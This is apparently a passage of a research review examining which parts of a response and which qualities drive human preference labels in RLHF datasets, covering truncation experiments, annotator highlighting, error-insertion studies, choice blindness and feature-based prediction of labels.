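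Prolific sells access to research participants, and its *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes that participant pool as a strength of HUMAINE. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are valuable, which is a reason for caution about its more flattering claims, such as that the crowd has good taste. This is less of a concern here, because the finding that four of the questions partly repeat the fifth makes those four seem less worth asking.

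### How one span could affect the rest

Because of the halo effect, one span could have a large influence even if an annotator reads every word, by changing how they judge everything else. The few-spans hypothesis therefore doesn't require annotators to skip or ignore most of a response, although it is easiest to believe if they do.

Suppose a response has five passages of equal weight. The opening is worth 8 and the others are worth 5 each, so the average is 5.6. Now suppose the annotator's judgement of each later passage shifts 20% of the way towards the opening. Each of those passages then seems worth 5.6, and the average rises to 6.08. Compared with a response worth 5 throughout, the good opening has added 1.08 points instead of 0.6. This is the same effect as giving the opening 36% of the weight instead of 20%.

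The difference is larger for longer responses. With ten passages, the opening would have 10% of the influence under plain averaging, but 28% with the same 20% shift. As more passages are added, its influence falls towards zero under plain averaging, but never below 20% with the halo effect. The 20% shift is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

Researchers could easily mistake this kind of halo effect for evidence of the whole-text hypothesis. If annotators rated every passage after reading the full response, they would score all the later passages slightly higher, and the label would look like a fair balance of them. Eye tracking would also show careful reading throughout.

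It is less clear whether a single span is enough to start the effect. Nisbett and Wilson changed nearly everything the lecturer said, and Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole responses. In 1946, Asch changed a single word in a list of traits, from "warm" to "cold", and this changed people's impression of the whole person. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that isolated adjectives are ambiguous, so the rest of the list can change what they mean. A sentence that gives an oven temperature is much less ambiguous. Experiments that insert one error into a response are more relevant, but they usually record annotators' overall choice and not how they judged the unchanged text.

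A direct test of the halo effect would use two versions of a response that differ only in one striking sentence. A separate group of annotators would read each version in full, then rate the accuracy of the same later paragraph. If there is no halo effect, the two groups should give that paragraph the same average rating. The striking sentence would have to be irrelevant to the paragraph's accuracy, such as a friendly greeting, because an annotator who has just seen a factual error has good reason to trust the next claim less.

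## How well the opening alone predicts the label

If an early passage can change how annotators see everything after it, the opening is the obvious place to look for one. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators rarely skip the opening, and primacy could give it extra weight. Researchers can also study openings without hiring annotators, by deleting the rest of both responses and checking whether a model can still learn which one won.

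Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the first half of each response was usually enough to predict the label. They conclude that the features separating chosen from rejected responses are mostly in the early part. This result is much more informative about preference datasets than about annotators, because people supplied few of the labels and because an opening can predict a label without having caused it.

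### Training on the first part of each response

The main experiment has three steps:

1. Keep only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response, chosen and rejected alike.
2. Train a reward model on the shortened pairs with the original labels and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The starting point was Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google.
3. Test the reward model on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with a known better response. The score is the share of pairs where the model ranks that response higher, so guessing gets 50%.

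Qi and colleagues repeated this on four datasets. Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow contain mostly responses from language models, while SHP contains comments people wrote on Reddit.

| Training data | Full text | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
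| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Accuracy barely fell when the models were given only the first half of each response, but it fell more when they were given only the first quarter. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the raw scores understate that loss. With the first quarter, the Skywork model kept 77% of its advantage over guessing, and the UltraFeedback model kept 57%.

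The small improvements from cutting responses are weak evidence that cutting helps. The paper reports one score per model, with no repeat runs, and its totals don't match the plain average of RewardBench's four categories. Both changes reverse direction on a plain average. Skywork falls from 75.9% with the full text to 75.2% with 40% of it, while UltraFeedback rises from 71.1% to 72.4%.

Accuracy also dropped sharply in ordinary conversation, which the totals don't show. On RewardBench's Chat category, the Skywork model fell from 80.7% with the full text to 70.4% with the first 40% and 59.8% with the first 25%. The category has 358 pairs, according to *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they judge, so the model went from 289 correct answers to 252 and then 214. That drop is far too large to be chance. UltraFeedback's Chat score barely moved, so the problem may be specific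 to Skywork.

The Skywork total stayed up at 40% because the Reasoning score rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. This is surprising because you would expect the end of a maths solution to matter. A flaw in the data might explain it. *RM-R1* reports that in about 30% of Skywork, mostly maths and code, the rejected responses contain a stray formatting marker and extra conversation turns that the chosen ones lack. A reward model can learn to spot these and nothing else. If they usually come late in the response, cutting would remove many of them and force the model to learn something more useful.

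It is also unclear how much this reward model could have learned from the later text. A small model that can't follow a long argument loses little accuracy when the argument is removed, so a stronger model might lose more. *RM-R1* lists several larger models that score above 90% on RewardBench.

A more direct check used UltraFeedback's own test pairs, with separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Their average accuracy was 88% on full responses, 87% on the first 40%, 79.5% on the first 20% and 70.5% on the first 10%. The first tenth therefore gave a bit over half of the full advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell most for instruction following, from 91% to 69%, and almost as much for truthfulness, from 85% to 64%, perhaps because a missed instruction or a false claim can appear anywhere in a response.

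These "openings" can be fairly long. Skywork responses average 527 tokens, so the first 40% is about 210 tokens, or roughly 160 words of prose. That is longer than the average complete response in PreferRead.

DPO seemed to need more text than the reward models did. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Skywork and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a fixed opponent. The length-corrected win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% with half the text and 21.1% with a quarter, which is no gain. But the test has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about three points, and even the 3.4-point gain from full responses barely exceeds that.

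### Who supplied the labels

Most of the Skywork labels came from AI models, although Qi and colleagues describe them as human-annotated. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that ArmoRM, a reward model, labeled 73% of the roughly 82,000 pairs, GPT-4 labeled 10%, and people labeled 17%.

Even the 17% figure is an overestimate. Nearly half of it comes from a safety dataset where, by rule, refusing wins if the request is harmful and complying wins if it is harmless. For the rest, about 9% of Skywork, people rated the helpfulness of each response, and the higher-rated response became the chosen one.

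UltraFeedback's labels came from a language model, and *UltraFeedback* (2023) presents the dataset as AI feedback. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), several models produced four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The top response became "chosen", and a random one of the other three became "rejected". Qi and colleagues don't say who labelled the RLHFlow pairs.

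If openings predict the labels that ArmoRM and GPT-4 assign, something other than skipped text must be responsible, because both models process every token. Skimming by annotators, the explanation that PreferRead might suggest, therefore can't account for these labels.

SHP is the only dataset of the four where human judgement clearly produced all the labels. Its preferred comment is the one that scored better in Reddit votes, and cutting the comments to 25% of their length lowered the model's score by only three points. Qi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the pattern isn't just a product of how language models write. But Reddit voters, unlike annotators, aren't asked to compare two comments. Many may read only one of them, and a vote can reward a joke. The SHP model was also weak on the harder categories. Its score on Chat-Hard fell from 60% to 53%, which is close to chance.

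To test how well openings predict the votes themselves, which RewardBench can't show, Qi and colleagues scored partial responses with an existing DPO model. The score, called the implicit reward, is how much more probable the DPO model makes a text than its reference model does. They cut both responses in each pair at various points and checked whether the chosen one scored higher. Accuracy rose as they included more text. The plots in the workshop version of their paper peak at around 75% for Skywork and 65% for SHP, so even scores for full comments predicted Reddit votes only modestly.

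### Length survives the cut

Cutting responses by percentage preserves their relative length, which is an obvious clue to the label. If the chosen response has 400 words and the rejected one has 200, cutting both to 25% leaves 100 and 50 words, so the chosen response is still twice as long. A reward model that only scored longer text higher would rank the two in the same order at every cut.

People's choices can depend heavily on length too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66% of human annotators' above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length, under the paper's assumptions. The opening could therefore predict the label partly because it indicates how long the whole response is.

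The fix is to cut both responses to the same number of tokens. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, did this for DPO by shortening the longer response to match the other one. In some runs they then cut both further. These are the length-controlled win rates for a 7B Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback:

| Share kept | Cut by percentage | Cut to equal length |
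| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 24.9% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 12.9% | 24.7% |

In the last row, the percentage column is for ordinary DPO on the full text, and the equal-length column is for the longer response cut to the length of the shorter one.

Cutting both responses to the same length helped at every step, and keeping only a quarter of the shorter response's length did nearly as well as keeping all of it. This is stronger evidence that openings carry information beyond length than the original experiment provided. But the labels again came from GPT-4, and the test measures how well the trained model writes. Nobody seems to have cut responses to equal lengths in a large set of human-labeled data and reported how well a reward model predicts the labels.

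### Openings that predict and openings that decide

Truncation experiments measure how well the opening predicts the label, but not whether changing the opening alone would have changed the label.

The opening can predict the label even when the annotator didn't rely on it. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One response opens with 9.9 and then compares the digits correctly, while the other opens with 9.11 and then compares them incorrectly. The first sentence is enough to predict the label, but an annotator who was unsure of the answer might have ignored both first sentences and chosen after checking the digits.

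Good openings usually lead to good endings, and Xiao and colleagues measured this on 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They cut both responses in each pair at various points, had two language models write new continuations, and scored the results with ArmoRM. Continuations of the chosen response's opening scored higher than continuations of the rejected one's, even when the opening was short. The gap grew at a slowing rate as the models received more of the original text.

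The link between the quality of a response's opening and the quality of its ending can make the opening look important even when it doesn't affect the label. Suppose annotators read only the endings and always pick the response with the better one. If the response with the better opening also has the better ending in 85% of pairs, the opening will predict 85% of the labels without influencing any of them.

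An opening can also reveal which model wrote the response. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for shortcuts like this, found that in a set of maths problems, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times the odds of being chosen. This is probably because one model used the phrase often and also got more answers right, rather than because people preferred the phrase itself.

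The same issue arises with screen recordings. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained reward models on only the first frames of each recording. The models agreed with the preference labels 64.4% of the time when given a single frame and 69.3% when given all 26, which span about five seconds. The first frame clearly contains a lot of information about the label, but this doesn't show that anyone made up their mind on seeing it.

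Xiao and colleagues warn that their method may fail in tasks like maths, where the answer at the end can decide which response is better. In one of their settings, cutting responses short changed the ranking of about 6% of pairs, and the method lowered the win rate by 2.8 points.

### Why DPO changes the first tokens most

Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO model with its reference copy at each token, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was largest over the first tokens and gradually shrank over later ones. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in three other open models.

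Qi and colleagues take this as support for their claim that the preference signal is near the start, but the way language models write would produce much the same pattern anyway. At each position, both models see the same preceding text. Once a response has begun with a refusal or a particular plan, most of what follows is predictable, so training has little left to change. Shao and colleagues found that later tokens reached probabilities of up to 0.9.

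*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that if the rest of a refusal follows naturally from its first few words, training mainly adjusts those words, because changing them is enough to change the whole response. The argument doesn't involve what annotators read, so training might still change the first words most even if someone labeled every pair by its last sentence.

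The pattern can also shift during training. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a variant of DPO on maths problems. Early in training, the gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses was largest in the middle and later parts, where the reasoning differed most. The largest gap then moved towards the beginning. Measuring only the finished model would have made the differences in the maths data look more concentrated at the beginning than they were.

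Qi and colleagues partly concede the point in the workshop version of their paper, where they say that limitations of DPO itself might explain the results of training on shortened responses.

### The missing control

The claim that the signal is concentrated in the opening needs a comparison with other parts of the response. Qi and colleagues did not train on the middle 40% or the last 40%, and no other study seems to have done so. If the last 40% worked just as well, we should conclude instead that responses repeat signs of quality throughout.

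Shao and colleagues came closest to testing how much the end of a response matters. Their version of DPO gives each token a weight that shrinks with position, and it performed better than ordinary DPO. When they set the decay factor slightly above 1, so that later tokens counted more, it performed worse than ordinary DPO.

This favours openings, but it is an imperfect control. The weights grow exponentially, so even a factor of 1.01 would give the 500th token about 145 times the weight of the first. Weights this uneven might hurt training wherever the useful information was. The model also still sees the opening when it predicts later tokens, so giving those tokens more weight doesn't isolate the ending.

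Results from a method called SamPO suggest a smaller role for the opening. SamPO evens out response lengths by counting tokens from random positions. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, it raised DPO's win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, while using equal-length openings raised it to 24.7%. Random tokens therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement without favouring the opening. With SimPO, a related method that already averages over length, random tokens didn't help but equal-length openings did, so the opening may still have some extra value.

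### Showing annotators only part of a response

An experiment with human annotators could settle much of this. Three groups would judge the same pairs of responses, one seeing only the openings, another only the endings, and the third the full text. The openings and endings should all have the same number of words, say 60, so that annotators can't infer the length of the full responses from them.

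In PreferRead, two annotators who read the same pair in full agreed only about 62% of the time, so that is a reasonable upper limit for how often labels based on the openings alone should match the full-text labels. If they matched about that often, the opening would contain nearly everything needed to predict the choice.

That still wouldn't show that openings determine the label, because the endings might match just as often. The most informative pairs are those where one response has the better opening and the other has the better ending. If openings determine the label, the full-text group should prefer the response with the better opening. About 200 of these pairs would be enough to detect a 60–40 split. If a fifth of all pairs conflict this way, the experiment needs about 1,000 pairs, or 9,000 labels with three annotators in each of the three groups. At $1 to $10 per label, it would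 cost $9,000 to $90,000.

The main difficulty is that an ending can be hard to judge without the text before it. A last paragraph that recommends "the second option" means little to someone who never saw the options. Labels from endings would then be noisier, and the full-text labels would match the opening labels more often just because the opening labels were more reliable. Using responses that are lists of separate tips would reduce this problem. Researchers should also check that annotators agree about as often within the endings group as within the openings group.

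## Which passages annotators point to and which edits change their choice

Researchers can ask annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked, or they can edit a response and check whether the choice changes. Marking produces a lot of detail with little effort, but it relies on annotators knowing their own reasons. Editing does not rely on this, and it tests more directly what causes the label.

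### What annotators mark

CH-Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed study so far of which passages annotators highlight. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and a small Llama model wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted passages in 100 answers and explained each highlight in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 reasons to dislike one. Four new annotators then highlighted passages in both answers to each question, ticked the reasons that applied, and chose the better answer.

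The resulting dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones, an average of 4.7 dislikes and 0.5 likes per response. The imbalance fits the finding that bad items often outweigh good ones, but annotators would probably dislike many spans anyway when a small model answers deliberately hard questions.

The highlights were also surprisingly long. Counting overlapping highlights twice, they contain about 115,000 words in total, or about 80 per highlight and 415 per response. A typical highlight was therefore closer in length to a paragraph than a phrase, and the highlights probably covered a large part of many answers. This somewhat weakens the few-spans hypothesis, although just one of the roughly five highlights in a response could still have determined the annotator's choice.

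How much text annotators highlight may depend on the kind of complaint, since a wrong date takes up only a few words but padding can fill a paragraph. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), 13% of the factual errors that experts marked in long answers ran over several sentences, compared with 36% of the irrelevant passages.

These highlights are hard to use as evidence about ordinary labels because annotators made them first and were then told, in the guidelines, to think about them before choosing a response. Highlighting a passage might have made it matter more to the choice, much as the error checklist in Hosking and colleagues' experiment seemed to change what annotators valued. CH-Wang and colleagues also don't seem to report how often annotators chose the response with fewer disliked spans, which would be the simplest check on whether the highlights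 relate to the choice.

The full task took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain A/B choice. The researchers say this is because comparing two long answers already takes careful reading and reasoning. But the extra 36 seconds would have to cover about ten highlights and forty ticked boxes per pair, so either annotators did some of their usual thinking while they highlighted, or the two sets of timings weren't quite comparable.

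### Why the highlights differ

All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa = 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. They often picked the same response but pointed to different parts of it. Similarly, PreferRead's annotators showed low overlap in the words they focused on.

CH-Wang and colleagues reply that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed. Nobody asked them to mark every good and bad passage, so one annotator might skip a span that another marked and still agree with the marking if asked. Two annotators might also mark the same problem with slightly different boundaries, and an exact-match measure does treat two 80-word highlights as different if one starts a word later.

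But omissions and boundaries are probably not the whole explanation. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts. Their totals were similar (176 and 154 in one set, 144 and 161 in another), so neither was much more thorough than the other. Yet on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their overlap scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the texts and the measure.

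*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) provides better evidence because each participant had to give a single answer. Fifty people read step-by-step solutions in six formats and said which step led most directly to the final answer. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, but agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format. Omissions can't explain this disagreement, so people seem to disagree about which part of a text matters most.

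People did better when there was a definite error to find. In another part of the study, the researchers inserted one error into some of the solutions. Participants picked the step with the error 95.5% of the time when the solution was a plain chain of steps, but only 52.2% when it followed a reusable template. These percentages match 21 of 22 trials and 12 of 23, so they are rough estimates. Still, they suggest that annotators can converge on a clear error even if they can't agree on what is important.

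*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model responses, uses a procedure that could test CH-Wang and colleagues' reply. Two native speakers mark errors separately, then check each other's marks, and the dataset keeps only the errors that both accept. If annotators in the highlighting study accepted most of each other's spans, that would suggest they disagreed mainly because each had left out spans they would have accepted. Even then, an accepted span might not have affected the second annotator's choice.

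### Training on the disliked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues also used the highlights to train a model. The original Llama model rewrote each answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right, which produced a chain of gradually improving versions. Each pair of neighbouring versions became a training example, with the later version as the chosen response. Four annotators then compared the trained models' answers:

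| Training data | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Ordinary A/B comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Neighbouring versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
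| All neighbouring versions | 1,303 | 1634 | (best model) |

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The best model is rated 1634 and the one trained on ordinary comparisons 1465, a gap of 169 points, so the best model should win about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the true advantage could be tiny or very large. The interval is this wide because the ratings for all seven models rest on just 263 comparisons over 40 prompts.

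The comparison isn't entirely fair either. The models trained on edits started from a version already trained on the full rewrites, while the A/B model started from the original. That extra step probably explains little, because on its own it left the rating almost unchanged, at 1377. The A/B model may also have had less data than the table suggests. If each comparison used two of the 277 responses, there should be about 138 pairs, not 277.

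The result is decent evidence that fixing what annotators complain about produces useful training data. It is much weaker evidence of what decided their choices, because the rewrites also gave the model better answers than either original. To test whether the highlighted passages decided the choices, researchers could fix one disliked passage in a rejected response, fix an unmarked passage of the same length in another copy, and see which edit leads more annotators to change their choice.

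### Errors, bad grammar and missing text

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared answers with deliberate flaws. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, then checked the answers by hand and edited them where needed. The versions included correct answers, answers with minor or major factual errors, and answers in the style of an English learner. Each came in a long form (about 100 words) and a short form (about 50). Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

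The researchers collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 crowd workers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the same comparisons. The table converts the paper's Elo ratings into how often the correct 100-word answer should beat each flawed version, counting a tie as half a win:

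| Flawed version | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% |

Halving an answer's length lowered crowd workers' preference for it more than adding several major errors did. Crowd workers would be expected to prefer a long answer with major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time, compared with 31% for experts. A single minor error had almost no effect on either group's preferences.

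The crowd workers seem to have missed the errors rather than forgiven them. When Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, crowd workers rated short answers with major errors at 955, almost the same as the 963 for short correct answers. Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests that a confident tone can hide errors, and Wu and Aji's flawed answers generally stated their errors as plain advice.

However, these edits changed more than the intended flaw. In the published example, the versions share hardly any sentences, so annotators may have responded to other differences. Shorter answers also contain less information, so preferring the longer one can be reasonable. The expert figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for the crowd.

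*JudgmentBench* also has people compare outputs of deliberately different quality. They preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, and leaving out any one annotator changed this by less than a percentage point. About two thirds of that 16.9-point advantage over chance is associated with length, which leaves about six points. Quality differences unrelated to length therefore seem to have had a fairly small effect on the choice.

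These results support the hypothesis that general qualities matter, at least for hurried annotators without relevant expertise. They also count against a strong version of the few-spans hypothesis, that any serious error decides the label, because the crowd workers seem to have missed most of the errors.

### Where the error appears

No experiment seems to have moved the same error to different places in a response and measured how human preference labels change. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an error's location might affect whether people find it, but they did not analyse this.

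Errors may be more common in the parts of a response that annotators read less. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two earlier studies that found more factual errors in the later parts of generated text. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators skip more words towards the end and warn that they might overlook relevant information. If both patterns hold for current models and longer responses, annotators will tend to miss errors where errors are most frequent.

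Huang, He and colleagues (2026) have already run the experiment on AI judges in *Long-form RewardBench*. They wrote pairs of responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted a false or harmful statement at various points in one response and a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same point in the other. This controls for the awkwardness of an inserted sentence, which would otherwise be confused with the effect of the false or harmful content.

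Across 7,200 pairs, the results depended on the type of judge. A reward model that outputs a single score was best at detecting errors near the end. GPT-4o, which gives its verdict in text, did worst with errors in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar pattern in financial documents, where language models detected errors best at the end, next best at the beginning and worst in the middle.

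None of this shows where people miss errors, because language models don't skim. But Huang and colleagues' paired insertions would work just as well with human annotators, and the responses could be much shorter.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) varied the order of errors across a series of AI-generated annotations that people checked. People who saw three errors at the start made more unnecessary corrections later, but the effect was small and may have been spurious. Early mistakes therefore don't seem to have left a strong impression of the AI's reliability. This doesn't rule out a primacy effect within one response, where the reader has more reason to connect an early mistake with what follows.

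### Do annotators know why they chose?

Highlights and written reasons help explain labels only if annotators know what influenced their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* is the classic argument that people often don't. In its best-known study, people picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people instead described differences that didn't exist.

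A common objection is that nobody could have discovered this effect by introspection, because it only shows up when you compare many people's choices, and each person made just one. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to report, and asking for one encouraged them to invent it. Someone who rejects a response because it names the wrong capital city can explain that choice much more easily. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt annotators' explanations when position, length or tone influenced them than when they consciously noticed an error.

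In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested annotators' reasons with a method called choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, researchers secretly swapped the face a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of each participant's 20 trials, Wu showed the rejected response instead. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%).

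In one trial, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised the second answer for its "specific and accurate information".

That example is striking but not typical. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which response they described, then checked the results manually:

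| Justification | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the response the participant really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Of the 111 specific justifications participants gave without reporting the swap, 62% described the response they had actually chosen. These participants apparently remembered something about their choice and either didn't read the new page properly or didn't want to complain. Nine people who reported none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often people were unaware of the swap.

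The task also made swaps easy to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably nearly tied, and the justification page never showed the two responses together. HelpSteer3's annotators write their reasons as part of the comparison, which should make those reasons more reliable. Even so, about a third of Wu's justifications were too vague to explain anything, and a fifth fitted a response the participant had rejected. Written reasons are better used as hypotheses to test with edits than as explanations.

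### How many wrong labels it takes

To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu also randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the training labels in Anthropic's dataset, then trained two small models (86 million and 2 billion parameters) on it. Wu measured the reward signal as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on test pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one.

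Halving the gap sounds worse than it is. If a fraction s of the labels is reversed at random, a response that would win with probability P appears to win with probability:

P′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(P − 1/2)

If 16% of labels are reversed, a response preferred 88% of the time appears to be preferred 76% of the time, and its score advantage falls from 2 points to about 1.15. The same response still comes out ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, so a perfect reward model would lose nearly half of this gap but still rank every pair correctly.

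The accuracy results fit this. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Wu considers this dangerous because developers who monitor only accuracy would hardly notice the reversed labels. The concern is fair, since the model trained with 10% of labels reversed ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Some of those differences would probably occur between two clean models too.

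Random reversals may also understate the effect of annotators' mistakes. When Wu reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Mistakes on close pairs could therefore do more harm than the overall error rate suggests, and annotators are probably least reliable on those pairs.

The swap experiment shows how poorly people monitor and explain their choices, but not how many labels are wrong. The swaps happened after participants had clicked, so an ordinary system would already have recorded their real choices. The two experiments together therefore don't show that 91% of labels are corrupt.

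### Annotators who contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice is a better way to measure unstable judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements by the same person in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score model responses, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The content of a standard greeting seems unlikely to explain that range.

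In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of equivalent prompts, about 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. Wording might explain some of these differences and inattention might explain others, although Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among annotators who passed attention checks.

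For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Annotators who were more consistent than average also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, so the inconsistency doesn't cancel out as random noise would.

The paper also says that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two groups. If they are the same size, removing one group moves the overall average by only about half as much. The difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency would favour people who see harm in nearly everything. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate.

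These are also ratings of single items, and annotators may be more consistent when choosing between two responses on the same screen. Developers could test this by repeating a small share of pairs without telling annotators, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest as an inexpensive check. If annotators reversed 20% of their own choices the second time, no explanation based only on the text could predict those labels perfectly, even if it correctly identified the passages that mattered.

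## Length, format and tone as predictors of the label

Length, format and tone are qualities of the whole response, while studies that mark or edit passages examine one part at a time. If such qualities decide labels, a short list of them should predict which response people choose. Several research teams have built lists that predict labels fairly well. But none tested whether its list predicts labels better than the best single passage does, and some of the "general" qualities that predict labels best are visible in one sentence.

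### Finding the differences before looking at the labels

Researchers who choose in advance which qualities to test can only find what they have already thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, had a program find the qualities instead, in three steps:

1. Find how paired responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in any one pair.
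2. Describe each feature in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. The researchers drop the feature if these judgements don't match its values better than chance.
3. Link the features to the labels. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning.

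Write z for the value of a feature and w for the difference in word count between responses A and B. The regression is then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γw)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the score gap. It includes the word count so that β measures what the feature adds when the two responses are equally long.

The labels are used only in the third step, so they can't influence which features the program finds. The descriptions are rough, however. About 20 of the 32 features passed the check in the second step, and the average correlation between a feature and its description was only 0.33.

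### How much a few features predict

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and compared its predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. They measured both by AUC, which compares two random pairs of responses, one that the left response won and one that the right response won. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the left response a better chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

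| Dataset | AUC from features | AUC from reward model | Share of the reward model's advantage over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (SHP) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

LMArena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four responses from one model. The paper's headline figure is that the features recover 67% of the reward model's advantage. This matches the average of these five shares, although the paper covers seven datasets.

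Four active features per pair recover two thirds of what a reward model can predict, which is a lot for so few features but much less than two thirds of the labels. The figure for LMArena is 93% partly because the reward model there is weak, with an AUC of 0.716, which leaves little to recover.

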